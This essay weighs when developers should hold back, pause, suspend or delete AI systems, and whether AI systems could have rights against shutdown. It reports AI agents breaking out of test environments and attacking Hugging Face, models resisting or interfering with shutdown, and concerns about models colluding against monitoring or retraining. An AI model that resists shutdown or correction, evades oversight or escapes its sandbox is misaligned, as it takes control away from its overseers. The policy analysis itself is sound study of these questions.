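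Economists call the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice *quasi-option value*. In the example it is 10, the difference in value between a hold that reveals the truth and one that reveals nothing.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. If a developer can learn about a system only by using it, putting the system on hold preserves the developer's options but doesn't help it choose between them. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also favours whichever choice people can reverse, which is not always the restriction, since destroying a model's weights is as irreversible as publishing them.

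### Why the evidence may come too late

Governments face the same choice about whole classes of systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities improved suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted that warning and built on the same analysis.

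The 2025 edition describes two kinds of rule that may make the dilemma less severe. Early-warning rules let a system run until new evidence of danger appears, and then require the developer to take protective measures. Under proof-of-safety rules, the developer must hold a model back until it provides evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

People who favour early action argue that an early-warning rule fails if the first clear warning is the disaster itself. The intrusions of 2026 are mixed evidence. They gave developers a serious warning and did little harm, as people who prefer to keep systems running would hope. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could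 take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the next incident of this kind may come too late to serve as a warning.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that policymakers who insist on evidence before they act can make that evidence harder to gather. Developers hold most of the records of how their systems behave, and a government that imposes no duties on them may never see those records. Google, for example, disclosed its Gemini intrusions four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper inquired. The argument more directly supports requiring developers to report incidents than stopping their systems.

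A danger may also become harder to stop as it grows. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. A driver should brake well before the edge, even if they can see exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

Suppose the skill that makes a system dangerous doubles every four months, and a halt takes two months to agree on and carry out. The skill will grow by a factor of about 1.4 in those two months, so the developer must begin the halt when the skill reaches about 70% of the dangerous level. If the skill doubles every two months, the developer must begin at 50%. If the tests might also understate the skill by half, the developer must begin when test results reach 25%.

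Faster progress therefore calls for earlier action even if nothing else changes. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance. Amodei's two main stated reasons for slowing down are this kind of acceleration and the Hugging Face breach.

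### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. The weak version holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, applies this version to the environment, saying that states should not postpone cost-effective measures because the science is uncertain when damage could be serious or irreversible. Few people object to the weak version, but people who accept it can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

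The strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulators to act whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the measures are expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every option, because precautions create risks too. For example, releasing an AI system that is good at finding software flaws could help criminals break into hospital computers, but withholding it could leave flaws in place that the hospitals' own security staff would have found. The strong version forbids both choices, so a regulator can appear to follow it only by ignoring one of the risks.

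The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that people should sometimes follow the *maximin* rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Always following this rule gives foolish results. In the invented example, it would mean rejecting even the hold that reveals the truth, because that hold's worst outcome is −2, while never releasing the system has a worst outcome of 0. The developer would give up an expected value of 16 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

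Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet conditions he took from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, not merely imagined.

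Ordinary misbehaviour by AI systems does not meet these conditions, because developers can measure how often it happens. Human extinction comes closer to meeting them, because its probability is disputed and almost everyone would find the outcome unacceptable, though critics would deny that the threat is realistic. Druzin and colleagues include it among the threats that could in theory call for precautionary regulation because the science is unsettled. They complain that opponents cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

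The condition about gains is harder to meet. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. People waiting for a treatment care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. A permanent ban could sacrifice most of those gains, but a hold of a few weeks sacrifices little, so Gardiner's principle supports short restrictions much more easily than lasting ones.

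Sunstein also accepted that catastrophic risks deserve special precautions when nobody can assign probabilities to them. His objection still applies if the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, for example by giving a less careful developer the lead.

### Reasons to keep systems in use

The most common argument against stopping is that a rival developer would get ahead. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, David Sacks says of China, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead."

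A rival weakens the case for a hold but does not necessarily defeat it. Suppose that, if the system in the example is dangerous, a rival will release a similar one anyway and cause a share k of the same harm. A hold that reveals whether the system is dangerous is then worth 16 − 10k, while releasing now is still worth 8, so the hold is better if the rival would cause less than 80% of the harm. This calculation leaves out any extra danger from the rival gaining the lead, which could make even a short hold harmful.

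According to WSOC-TV, Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A hold of a few weeks would use up only part of those gaps. But Amodei also hopes that slowing down could add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. American developers could not delay that long without losing their lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress follows American progress. If so, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, though neither Westover nor Sacks can show by how much.

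Some evidence about how a system behaves can be obtained only by releasing it. OpenAI's simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer with GPT-5.4, but the company learned from the release that it had become more common. A limited release can supply some of this evidence at lower risk. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, releasing the system to one user in twenty causes about a twentieth of the harm. This does not help if a single malicious user could cause all of it.

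A developer can also learn from a model that it has not released. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now worth having. His argument gives developers a reason to build capable models and study them before release, and it implies that they would have learned very little by stopping too early.

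Jensen Huang argues that frightening people about AI is itself harmful. He worries that such warnings could put young people off college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). He has also said that constant pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). Neither article gives evidence that warnings have had these effects.

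Even well-judged decisions to hold back a system will usually look like mistakes afterwards. If a developer holds back ten systems that each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will turn out to be harmless. Outsiders could then reasonably conclude that the developer exaggerates the danger, unless it had told them the odds in advance.

### Preparing for failures instead of preventing them

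In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to adapt. They recommend responding to uncertainty with policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. Such policies include stronger software defences, protection for whistleblowers and public reporting of incidents. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

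Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that people should examine how a disaster could actually happen. ("P(doom)" means somebody's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The article argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than either side admits, so the necessary measures are less sweeping. It acknowledges the danger, noting that software can do terrible damage without acting on motives of its own.

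Resilience reduces the loss from releasing a dangerous system. If better defences halved the harm in the invented example, releasing now would be worth 13 instead of 8, while the hold that reveals whether the system is dangerous would still be worth 16. If they prevented 80% of the harm, the two choices would be worth the same. A society that could patch its software quickly would have much less reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking.

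Building those defences takes time, which a hold can provide. Security staff who get access to a model before criminals do can use it to find and fix flaws, so resilience and restriction often work together. They conflict when a restriction keeps the model from the people who would build the defences, or when a policy of resilience assumes that society will survive the first failure. Society probably would survive a wave of computer break-ins. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is much harder to defend for an engineered pandemic, because no repair afterwards would help the people who had died.

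### The ethics of striking first

Philosophers and lawyers have long debated when one state may attack another that has not yet attacked it. Their best-known test comes from the Caroline affair of 1837, when forces from British-ruled Canada crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that such an attack was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also said the force used had to be reasonable and not excessive.

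Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first at a "sufficient threat", even if the threat is not immediate. The enemy must have shown an intention to cause injury and must be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this standard.

Webster's test, applied literally to AI, would forbid a developer to hold a system until there was no time left to deliberate or to run tests that might show the hold was unnecessary. His test is strict because war kills people and because a state can easily invent a threat to excuse attacking its neighbour. A developer that holds its own model kills nobody and can lift the hold later, so imminence is not a sensible condition for a hold.

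Walzer's conditions apply better to AI systems, with some adaptation. A measured propensity for harmful behaviour can take the place of an intention to injure, which an AI system may not have in any ordinary sense. A dangerous capability, together with the access needed to use it, resembles active preparation. But a mild measure need not meet every condition. When OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026, it was worried mainly about the model's capabilities and had not shown that the model was inclined to use them harmfully. The pause was still easy to justify because it was temporary and affected only OpenAI's own work.

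Webster's requirement that there be no other choice of means matters more for severe measures. If suspending a system contains the danger, its developer has another choice, so the danger cannot justify deleting the weights. Waiting must also increase the risk for early action to be justified. If a monitor could reliably stop the system before it did serious harm, neither Walzer nor Webster would give the developer a reason to act sooner.

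These tests apply in full when someone proposes to stop another country's systems. Westover would like an international ban on developing AI until there is a science of building it safely. If that fails, he proposes sabotaging China's AI development to gain time for safety work. Building a powerful model is not in itself evidence of an intention to injure anyone, so on the facts he gives, the plan fails Walzer's first condition. Sabotage may be less destructive than war, but it lacks the features that make it easy to defend a developer holding back its own model.

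### What each side would have to believe

Amodei wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, with outside evaluators checking that they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed in September that pacing does not mean stopping.

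The case for slowing AI development holds only if present tests are too unreliable to justify full speed and the extra time would make the tests or the safeguards good enough to justify continuing. Developers can already estimate how often a model commits common kinds of misbehaviour, and those estimates could improve with time. They cannot yet show that a capable model would attempt catastrophic actions rarely enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it could not. This gap is serious because Amodei's promise to stop offers little protection if the company's tests would fail to detect the danger that should trigger it.

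Huang rejects the forecasts. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as saying there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause societal collapse, Huang replied that the 10% was "not grounded on science". Scribner notes that Hinton himself has called such estimates a "wild guess". But evidence too weak to support 10% is also too weak to support zero, which is a far more confident prediction.

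Huang also says that people who predict doom have a "horrible" track record. Failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust particular forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about whether extinction will happen, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

Huang's practical advice depends less on the 0%. He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, wants companies to put engineering effort into safety and verification, and says they should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could accept that sentence. To conclude that no broader slowdown is necessary, Huang would have to believe that ordinary engineering tests will reveal a dangerous system before it does serious harm. Anthropic and Meta wrongly believed that their test systems were isolated, which is evidence against that assumption, but the tests that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra support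 it.

Sacks thinks the companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and do so if their unreleased models were dangerous enough, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that they already had commercial reasons to slow down, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose a company to huge compensation claims. He opposes an official approval process, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules.

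Sacks's position depends on developers' private tests being reliable and on developers acting on bad results even when a rival is close behind. Liability gives them some reason to act when a court could trace the harm to them and they could afford to pay for it. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate. Sacks also said of frontier AI, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." If that means developers must prove control before continuing, it is a stricter rule than Amodei's, because no developer can yet rule out rare catastrophic behaviour.

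Each side also questions the other's motives. Sacks suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would hinder competitors, and the investor Michael Burry calls their warnings self-serving. Huang's company might sell fewer chips in a slowdown. These interests are good reasons to check a person's claims about reliability, but they do not show whether the claims are true.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until federal rules exist. Sanders said that somebody racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator.

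Westover argues for stopping because he believes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He therefore expects that companies under pressure to continue would produce weak safety arguments and that auditors would approve them. He acknowledges that a pause might last too long, delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build powerful systems first.

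Westover's conclusion does not require a very high probability of catastrophe. In the invented example, a developer that can learn nothing from a hold should refuse to release the system once the probability of danger exceeds 17%. But Westover must believe that tests are much worse at showing safety than at showing danger. That is plausible, since one real break-in proves that a system can attack outsiders, while thousands of clean runs cannot prove that it never will. He must also expect the science of risk assessment to improve during the pause, because otherwise there would be no reason to end it.

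A permanent ban requires the stronger belief that no future test could justify building the systems it covers. It also requires reliable capability predictions, because someone would have to recognise that a system would surpass human abilities before its developer finished building it.

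## Whether the AI system has a claim against being shut down

The thresholds worked out so far include only losses to people. If an AI system is merely a tool, the thresholds are complete, because shutting down a harmless system hurts its developer and users but not the system itself. The calculation changes only if some AI systems have interests or rights of their own, and experts disagree about whether any do or could.

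*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some of today's AI systems may already have wellbeing, so that things can go better or worse for them. It concedes that its arguments are inconclusive and that the uncertainty may never go away, but considers the chance of wellbeing high enough to count against harming such systems without good reason. Alexander and Simon (2026) judge in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for being persons. The dispute is partly about what gives anything moral standing. Many experts think a system must be able to feel or experience things, and some of them think only a living brain can. But some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought real goals or desires mattered more than subjective experience.

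A developer that takes the possibility seriously can add it to the threshold formula. Let w be the probability that the system has interests that matter morally, and S the loss that the restriction would then cause it. The system suffers that loss whether or not it is dangerous, so the restriction does more good than harm when:

pM > (1 − p)F + wS

In the invented example, the threshold for permanent withdrawal was 23%, with M at 100 and F at 30. Suppose the developer also deleted the weights, and deletion would cause the system a loss of 200 if it has interests. A 10% chance that it has interests would raise the threshold to about 38%. The threshold for a brief hold would stay at about 1% if the hold caused the system little or no loss.

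### Confining people for what they might do

The closest human case is preventive detention, in which a state confines people because it predicts that they will hurt others. The usual objection is that this punishes people for things they have not done. Some of them would never have done those things, but confinement prevents them from proving it.

The philosophical article *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (Schoeman, 1981; first published in 1979) compared preventive detention with quarantine. States confine people who may carry an infectious disease, although these people have done nothing wrong and nobody means to punish them. Schoeman argued that a civil process could treat dangerous people similarly if someone developed a valid measure of the threat they posed. Officials would reassess detainees often and release them once the threat had passed, and detainees would avoid the stigma of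 criminal detention. He did not recommend adopting the practice, because practical and legal problems remained.

Critics of the comparison between preventive detention and quarantine reply that a sick person infects others without choosing to, whereas a person who commits a crime chooses to do so. They conclude that confining someone in advance treats them as an animal that cannot understand why harming people is wrong. Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, considers offenders whom a state keeps locked up after they have served their punishment. He points out that a barrier down the middle of a motorway also restrains drivers just as it would restrain animals, and no driver has reason to feel insulted. A state can also combine detention with therapy that appeals to a detainee's reason, which shows that it does not regard them as an animal.

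Another objection to preventive detention, that detainees don't deserve further confinement, also applies to quarantine. Douglas concludes that preventive detention is not always worse than quarantine but leaves open whether it usually is.

The objection about choice applies to an AI system only if the system can respond to moral reasons. Otherwise, restricting it because of a measured failure rate is much more like quarantine. A developer whose system can respond to moral reasons has a reason to try instructing it as well as restraining it. Clear instructions made OpenAI's o3 much less likely to interfere with its shutdown, though a system can follow an instruction without understanding why it is right.

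### What American courts have required

In most US civil lawsuits, a plaintiff has to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The US Supreme Court decided in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that this was not enough to confine somebody in a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him, and two psychiatrists had testified that he was probably dangerous. The justices required "clear and convincing" evidence that a person is mentally ill and dangerous. They reasoned that the individual should not bear as much of the risk of error as society, because a mistake would hurt him much more than it would hurt the state. In the threshold formula, this standard corresponds to a threshold above 50%.

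Addington had wanted the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The court refused because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard, even for patients who badly needed treatment. It also expected doctors and relatives to notice a mistaken commitment and have it corrected.

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a law that lets federal judges detain people awaiting trial. The government must show by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where both sides argue, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court upheld a law for confining sex offenders after their sentences had ended. Kansas had chosen to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that an offender had a mental abnormality that made him likely to offend again.

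In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted a lower standard of proof for committing a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity. A preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, was enough because his criminal act had already been proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Similarly, a developer can rely on weaker tests when a system has already harmed somebody than when the developer has only a forecast of harm.

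These standards govern how sure a court must be of a person's condition, not how probable the harm must be. A judge could be certain that a man has a 30% chance of attacking someone. Similarly, a developer could prove beyond doubt that its model attacks outsiders in one run in 10,000 and still have to decide whether that rate justifies a restriction.

### How well predictions about people have done

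*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the largest test of these predictions among the studies here. It combined results from 73 samples in 13 countries, covering nearly 25,000 people, of whom 24% offended over an average of about four years. It compared these outcomes with the predictions of nine widely used tools, some of which calculate a score while others guide a professional's judgement.

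The tools for predicting violence rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but they also gave those ratings to 64% of the people who did not. In a typical sample, 41% of the people they flagged went on to be violent, so most of the flags were false alarms. The figure was 23% for sexual offences and 52% for offences of any kind, according to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

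The tools identified so many of the violent people largely because they flagged most of the people they assessed. In the typical violence sample, about 32% of people became violent, and a tool with these error rates would flag 73% of such a sample. The low-risk ratings were more useful for deciding whom to release, since 91% of the people who received them committed no violence. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

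A state rarely learns how many of its detainees were harmless, because it does not release the people it considers dangerous. New York became an exception in 1966. It had kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his sentence ended, because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary one. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had been entitled to a jury trial and a proper review of whether he was dangerous. The state then had to move 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to ordinary ones, where many of the staff feared them.

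Steadman reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) that only 26 of the 967 Baxstrom patients (2.7%) went back to a secure hospital in the four years after leaving one. In a sample of 246 whom Steadman studied more closely, 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside it. Of the 121 in that sample who returned to the community, police arrested 21 (17%) and courts convicted nine, who had three convictions for serious crimes between them.

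The psychiatrists' judgements may have had some predictive value, although four in five of the patients they had held back had no recorded assault. Of the 359 other patients they had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling, only 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of those held back. But the approved patients were at least ten years older on average, and more of them died during the study, which could account for much of the difference.

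Steadman warned against applying these results to new patients. The Baxstrom patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived. If so, the predictions about them were once accurate but went out of date without anyone checking, and their earlier dangerousness would not excuse the length of their confinement.

### A right to exist, and an off-switch

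Alexander and Simon's legal argument about AI depends on a restriction that would do little harm to a system wrongly judged dangerous. They suppose that some future AI system is a *natural person*, which means that a state recognises its rights but does not create them, as is the case for human beings. A company is a person only because a state made it one, and the state can dissolve it, so an AI system with a company's status would raise no new problem.

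To qualify as a natural person, a system might need to reason, govern itself, keep a single identity over time and perhaps be conscious. Alexander and Simon would also require moral alignment, which might include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They take no position on whether anyone should build such a system.

They next suppose that this system would have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human's right to life. Deleting the system would infringe that right, but suspending it would not, as long as the operator saved its weights and state, because the same system could later resume. Suspension would limit only the system's liberty, a lesser right that states often restrict, for example through quarantine or imprisonment.

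An AI system's claim against being shut down would compete with people's rights to life and security, which states have a duty to protect. When rights conflict, courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would achieve it (the principle of the least restrictive means). If suspending the system would keep people safe, a government may suspend it but has no justification for deleting it.

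The remaining question is how much of a hearing the system should get. For people, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the interest the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will reach the wrong result (and how far further safeguards would reduce it), and the government's own interest. If a suspected danger is urgent and the suspension will last a week, the system has little to lose and a hearing beforehand might leave time for the harm to happen, so the hearing can come afterwards. If the suspension has lasted a year, the emergency is over and the system has more at stake, so the case for a full hearing is much stronger.

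Alexander and Simon propose a process modelled partly on quarantine and partly on commitment to a hospital. A specialised AI system without rights would watch for signs of danger and suspend any system that showed them. AI systems with rights would also promise to report themselves if they noticed dangerous goals developing. A board of people and AI systems would then decide whether to restart the suspended system. Because the system could not speak for itself while switched off, a representative it had named in advance would do so. The board would review the suspension at set intervals, and the government would have to justify continuing it. A system that had already done serious harm would get a full trial, and Alexander and Simon would treat deletion after a conviction as a death penalty.

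They acknowledge that using probabilities to identify dangerous systems in advance "may be the most controversial part of the proposed system". They defend this by citing existing practices such as scores that predict reoffending, no-fly lists and laws like the one in *Hendricks*. These precedents show that American law has tolerated such predictions, but not that the predictions were accurate. The figures from Fazel and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system with a similar error rate would mostly suspend harmless AI systems. That might be acceptable if each suspension were short and did the AI system almost no harm, so the quality of the review matters more than that of the first alarm.

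Alexander and Simon say that systems nobody could morally align would probably not count as persons, and so would have no right against being switched off. But someone would have to identify those systems, using the same kinds of test that a deceptive model could pass and a harmless one could fail. A harmless system that failed could then lose its protection against deletion as well as its liberty.

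### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Testers can run a model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, and can continue while it is withdrawn from use. Nobody can test a person this way to see how often they would attack someone. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so what one copy does is direct evidence of what another would do in the same conditions, whereas a risk tool's prediction about a person has to be based on other people's records. The evidence from testing a model is weaker if the model recognises that it is in a test. Testing could also wrong a system that has interests, since, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes, many standard safety tests work by deceiving the model about its situation.

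Suspension is also much easier on an AI system than detention is on a person. The Baxstrom patients lived through every year of their confinement and could not get those years back. Alexander and Simon compare a suspended system to someone in dreamless sleep who does not age, and say that it suffers nothing and gives up no future opportunities. The last claim seems too strong for a system with its own projects, because after a five-year suspension a project may have ended and the people involved may have moved on. Such a system would still lose far less than a prisoner.

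A court that wrongly commits a patient confines one person, but a decision about a model usually covers every copy of it. How many individuals a mistake affects depends on what counts as an individual. A language model is a single set of weights, but it may be used in billions of short, separate conversations, and it can take on a different character in each. Suspending the model affects one individual if the model itself is the individual, but could affect millions if each running agent is one. In that case, saving the weights would preserve none of the agents unless the operator also saved each agent's state.

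Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, so they want regular reviews. A right to review may achieve little, however. Kansas promised yearly reviews to people detained under its sex offender law, and other states passed similar laws, but in the mid-2010s the vast majority of the several thousand people confined under these laws had still not been released. Alexander and Simon would therefore require the government to show at each review that no new safety technique could fix the system without harming its autonomy. They also suggest that the government might have to fund research into such techniques every year.

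Anthropic has promised to keep some models' weights, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. As Alexander and Simon describe it, the November 2025 commitment covers every model that the company has released to the public or used significantly inside the company, and lasts at least as long as the company does. They cite it as evidence that a developer can preserve weights without going bankrupt. But the commitment would lapse if Anthropic failed, and keeping the weights does not by itself preserve the state of each running agent. The commitment also excludes models that the company stops before release and before much internal use, which are the models a developer is most likely to shut down on a prediction alone.

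### Whether rights would endanger the off-switch

Several prominent figures think that giving AI systems rights would be dangerous because it could stop people from switching off a system that threatened them. Alexander and Simon name the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio has called demands for AI rights a "huge mistake". Tegmark and Harari argued at Davos in January 2026 against granting rights to machines and then building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Several American states have passed or proposed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood.

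Alexander and Simon reply that these critics compare a system that has rights with an obedient tool, when the alternative may be a capable system that resists. Filing legal papers to suspend a cooperative system could be easier than fighting one that expects deletion. They draw on the *off-switch game*, a mathematical model in which whether a machine lets a person switch it off depends partly on how much it expects to lose. A credible promise to restart the system would reduce that loss and so make resistance less worthwhile.

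Promising to preserve an AI system's weights may make it less likely to resist shutdown. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, models resisted more when Palisade described the shutdown as permanent. But some resisted even without that warning, apparently to finish a task, and preserving their weights would not get the task finished on time. The promise also works only if the system believes it.

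The critics' fear of delay is weaker against this proposal, since the system is suspended before the hearing. They have a stronger case about what could happen after the suspension. A board might restart a dangerous system because its representative argued well, or because the system had persuaded many people that it was suffering. A ban on deletion would also leave dangerous weights in storage, where somebody could steal or restart them. Alexander and Simon admit that a "modicum of risk" would remain. If a system could cause a catastrophe, even a small risk could outweigh everything the system stood to lose.

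Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that making AI safe is in tension with treating it well. This tension does not depend on legal rights. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier work on AI welfare by Long and others counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms on their face, although developers rely on all four to keep AI under control. The paper adds that if a model regarded them as harms, it might protect other models from being monitored or shut down. This would undermine safety methods in which one model checks another, but nobody has yet shown that concern for other models leads current models to collude in this way.

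*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that any states in an AI system that resemble wellbeing will affect how it behaves, whatever its moral status, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* also thought that AI welfare and safety could support each other. They doubted that people would ever grant AI systems rights that didn't benefit people, and suggested starting with rights to own property and make contracts, which might also make AI safer.

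Developers could avoid the conflict if they could build AI that was certain not to be conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends this partly because such a system would have no selfish moral reason to refuse a shutdown, and people could retire it or wipe its memory with a clear conscience. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and people who think having goals is enough for moral standing would not be reassured. A system without consciousness might still resist shutdown so that it could finish its work.

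If an AI system has a claim against its developer, retraining may threaten the system more than a pause does. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency will usually try to train it away. Alexander and Simon expect forced retraining to be controversial, since one philosopher they cite likens it to brainwashing. A heavily retrained model might not be the same individual as before, even though nobody deleted anything. The developer could reduce that risk by saving a copy of the original weights and state before retraining. The copy would need storage space and protection from theft, but the developer could use it to restore the original system if the prediction of danger proved wrong.

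## Choosing, reviewing and lifting a restriction

A developer that decides to act needs a measure that blocks the way the danger would reach people. Filtering customers' requests does not stop an agent from breaking out of the company's own tests, and customers can keep using an already released model while training is paused.

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams compiled an early list of such measures, drawing on how security teams respond to computer intrusions. The list runs from limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, to shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reuses the list and describes the measures as a spectrum of options that developers can combine.

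That list was for models already in public use. In 2026 much of the danger arose inside AI companies, so the scale below adds limits on internal use, holds on release and pauses in training. The times are rough estimates that assume the developer has prepared.

| Measure | Danger it stops | Main cost | Speed | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Misuse by people outside a trusted group | Honest people lose access | Minutes to hours | Yes |
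| Limits on tools or functions | Particular dangerous uses | Filters block harmless requests too | Hours with a filter ready, weeks without | Yes |
| Limits on internal use | Harm by the model during development | Slower research | Hours to days | Yes |
| Hold on release | Misuse and accidents among the public | Lost income; users wait | Immediate | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Pause in training | Misbehaviour in training; growing capability | Idle computers; later models | Hours | Yes, from a saved copy |
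| Suspension of a running service | All harm through that service | Customers' products stop working | Hours | Yes, though customers may not return |
| Permanent withdrawal | The same, indefinitely | Everyone loses the model's benefits | Hours | Only while the weights survive |
| Deletion | Theft and restarting as well | Lost investment and evidence | Hours to days, if there are many backups | No |

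The order is approximate. A long pause in training can cost a developer more than suspending a little-used service, although suspension takes away something customers already had.

A developer can restrict access by blocking particular users or by admitting only those on an approved list. An approved list is stricter, but it lets the developer keep serving users such as a power company after cutting off everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which even an approved list is unsafe, because attackers could use a leaked rival model to break into the approved accounts. The developer therefore shuts its model down for everyone.

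A cap on the number of requests reduces harm that grows with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but it gives little protection when a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

A developer can limit a model's functions, for example by removing web browsing or filtering out dangerous answers. It can also try to train a dangerous skill away. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common method, training on human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous answers. Anyone who gets round the training may still be able to use the skill.

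Developers can restrict internal use of a model before it has any customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model like GPT-6 Astra must pass an evaluation of its behaviour before the company's staff may use it.

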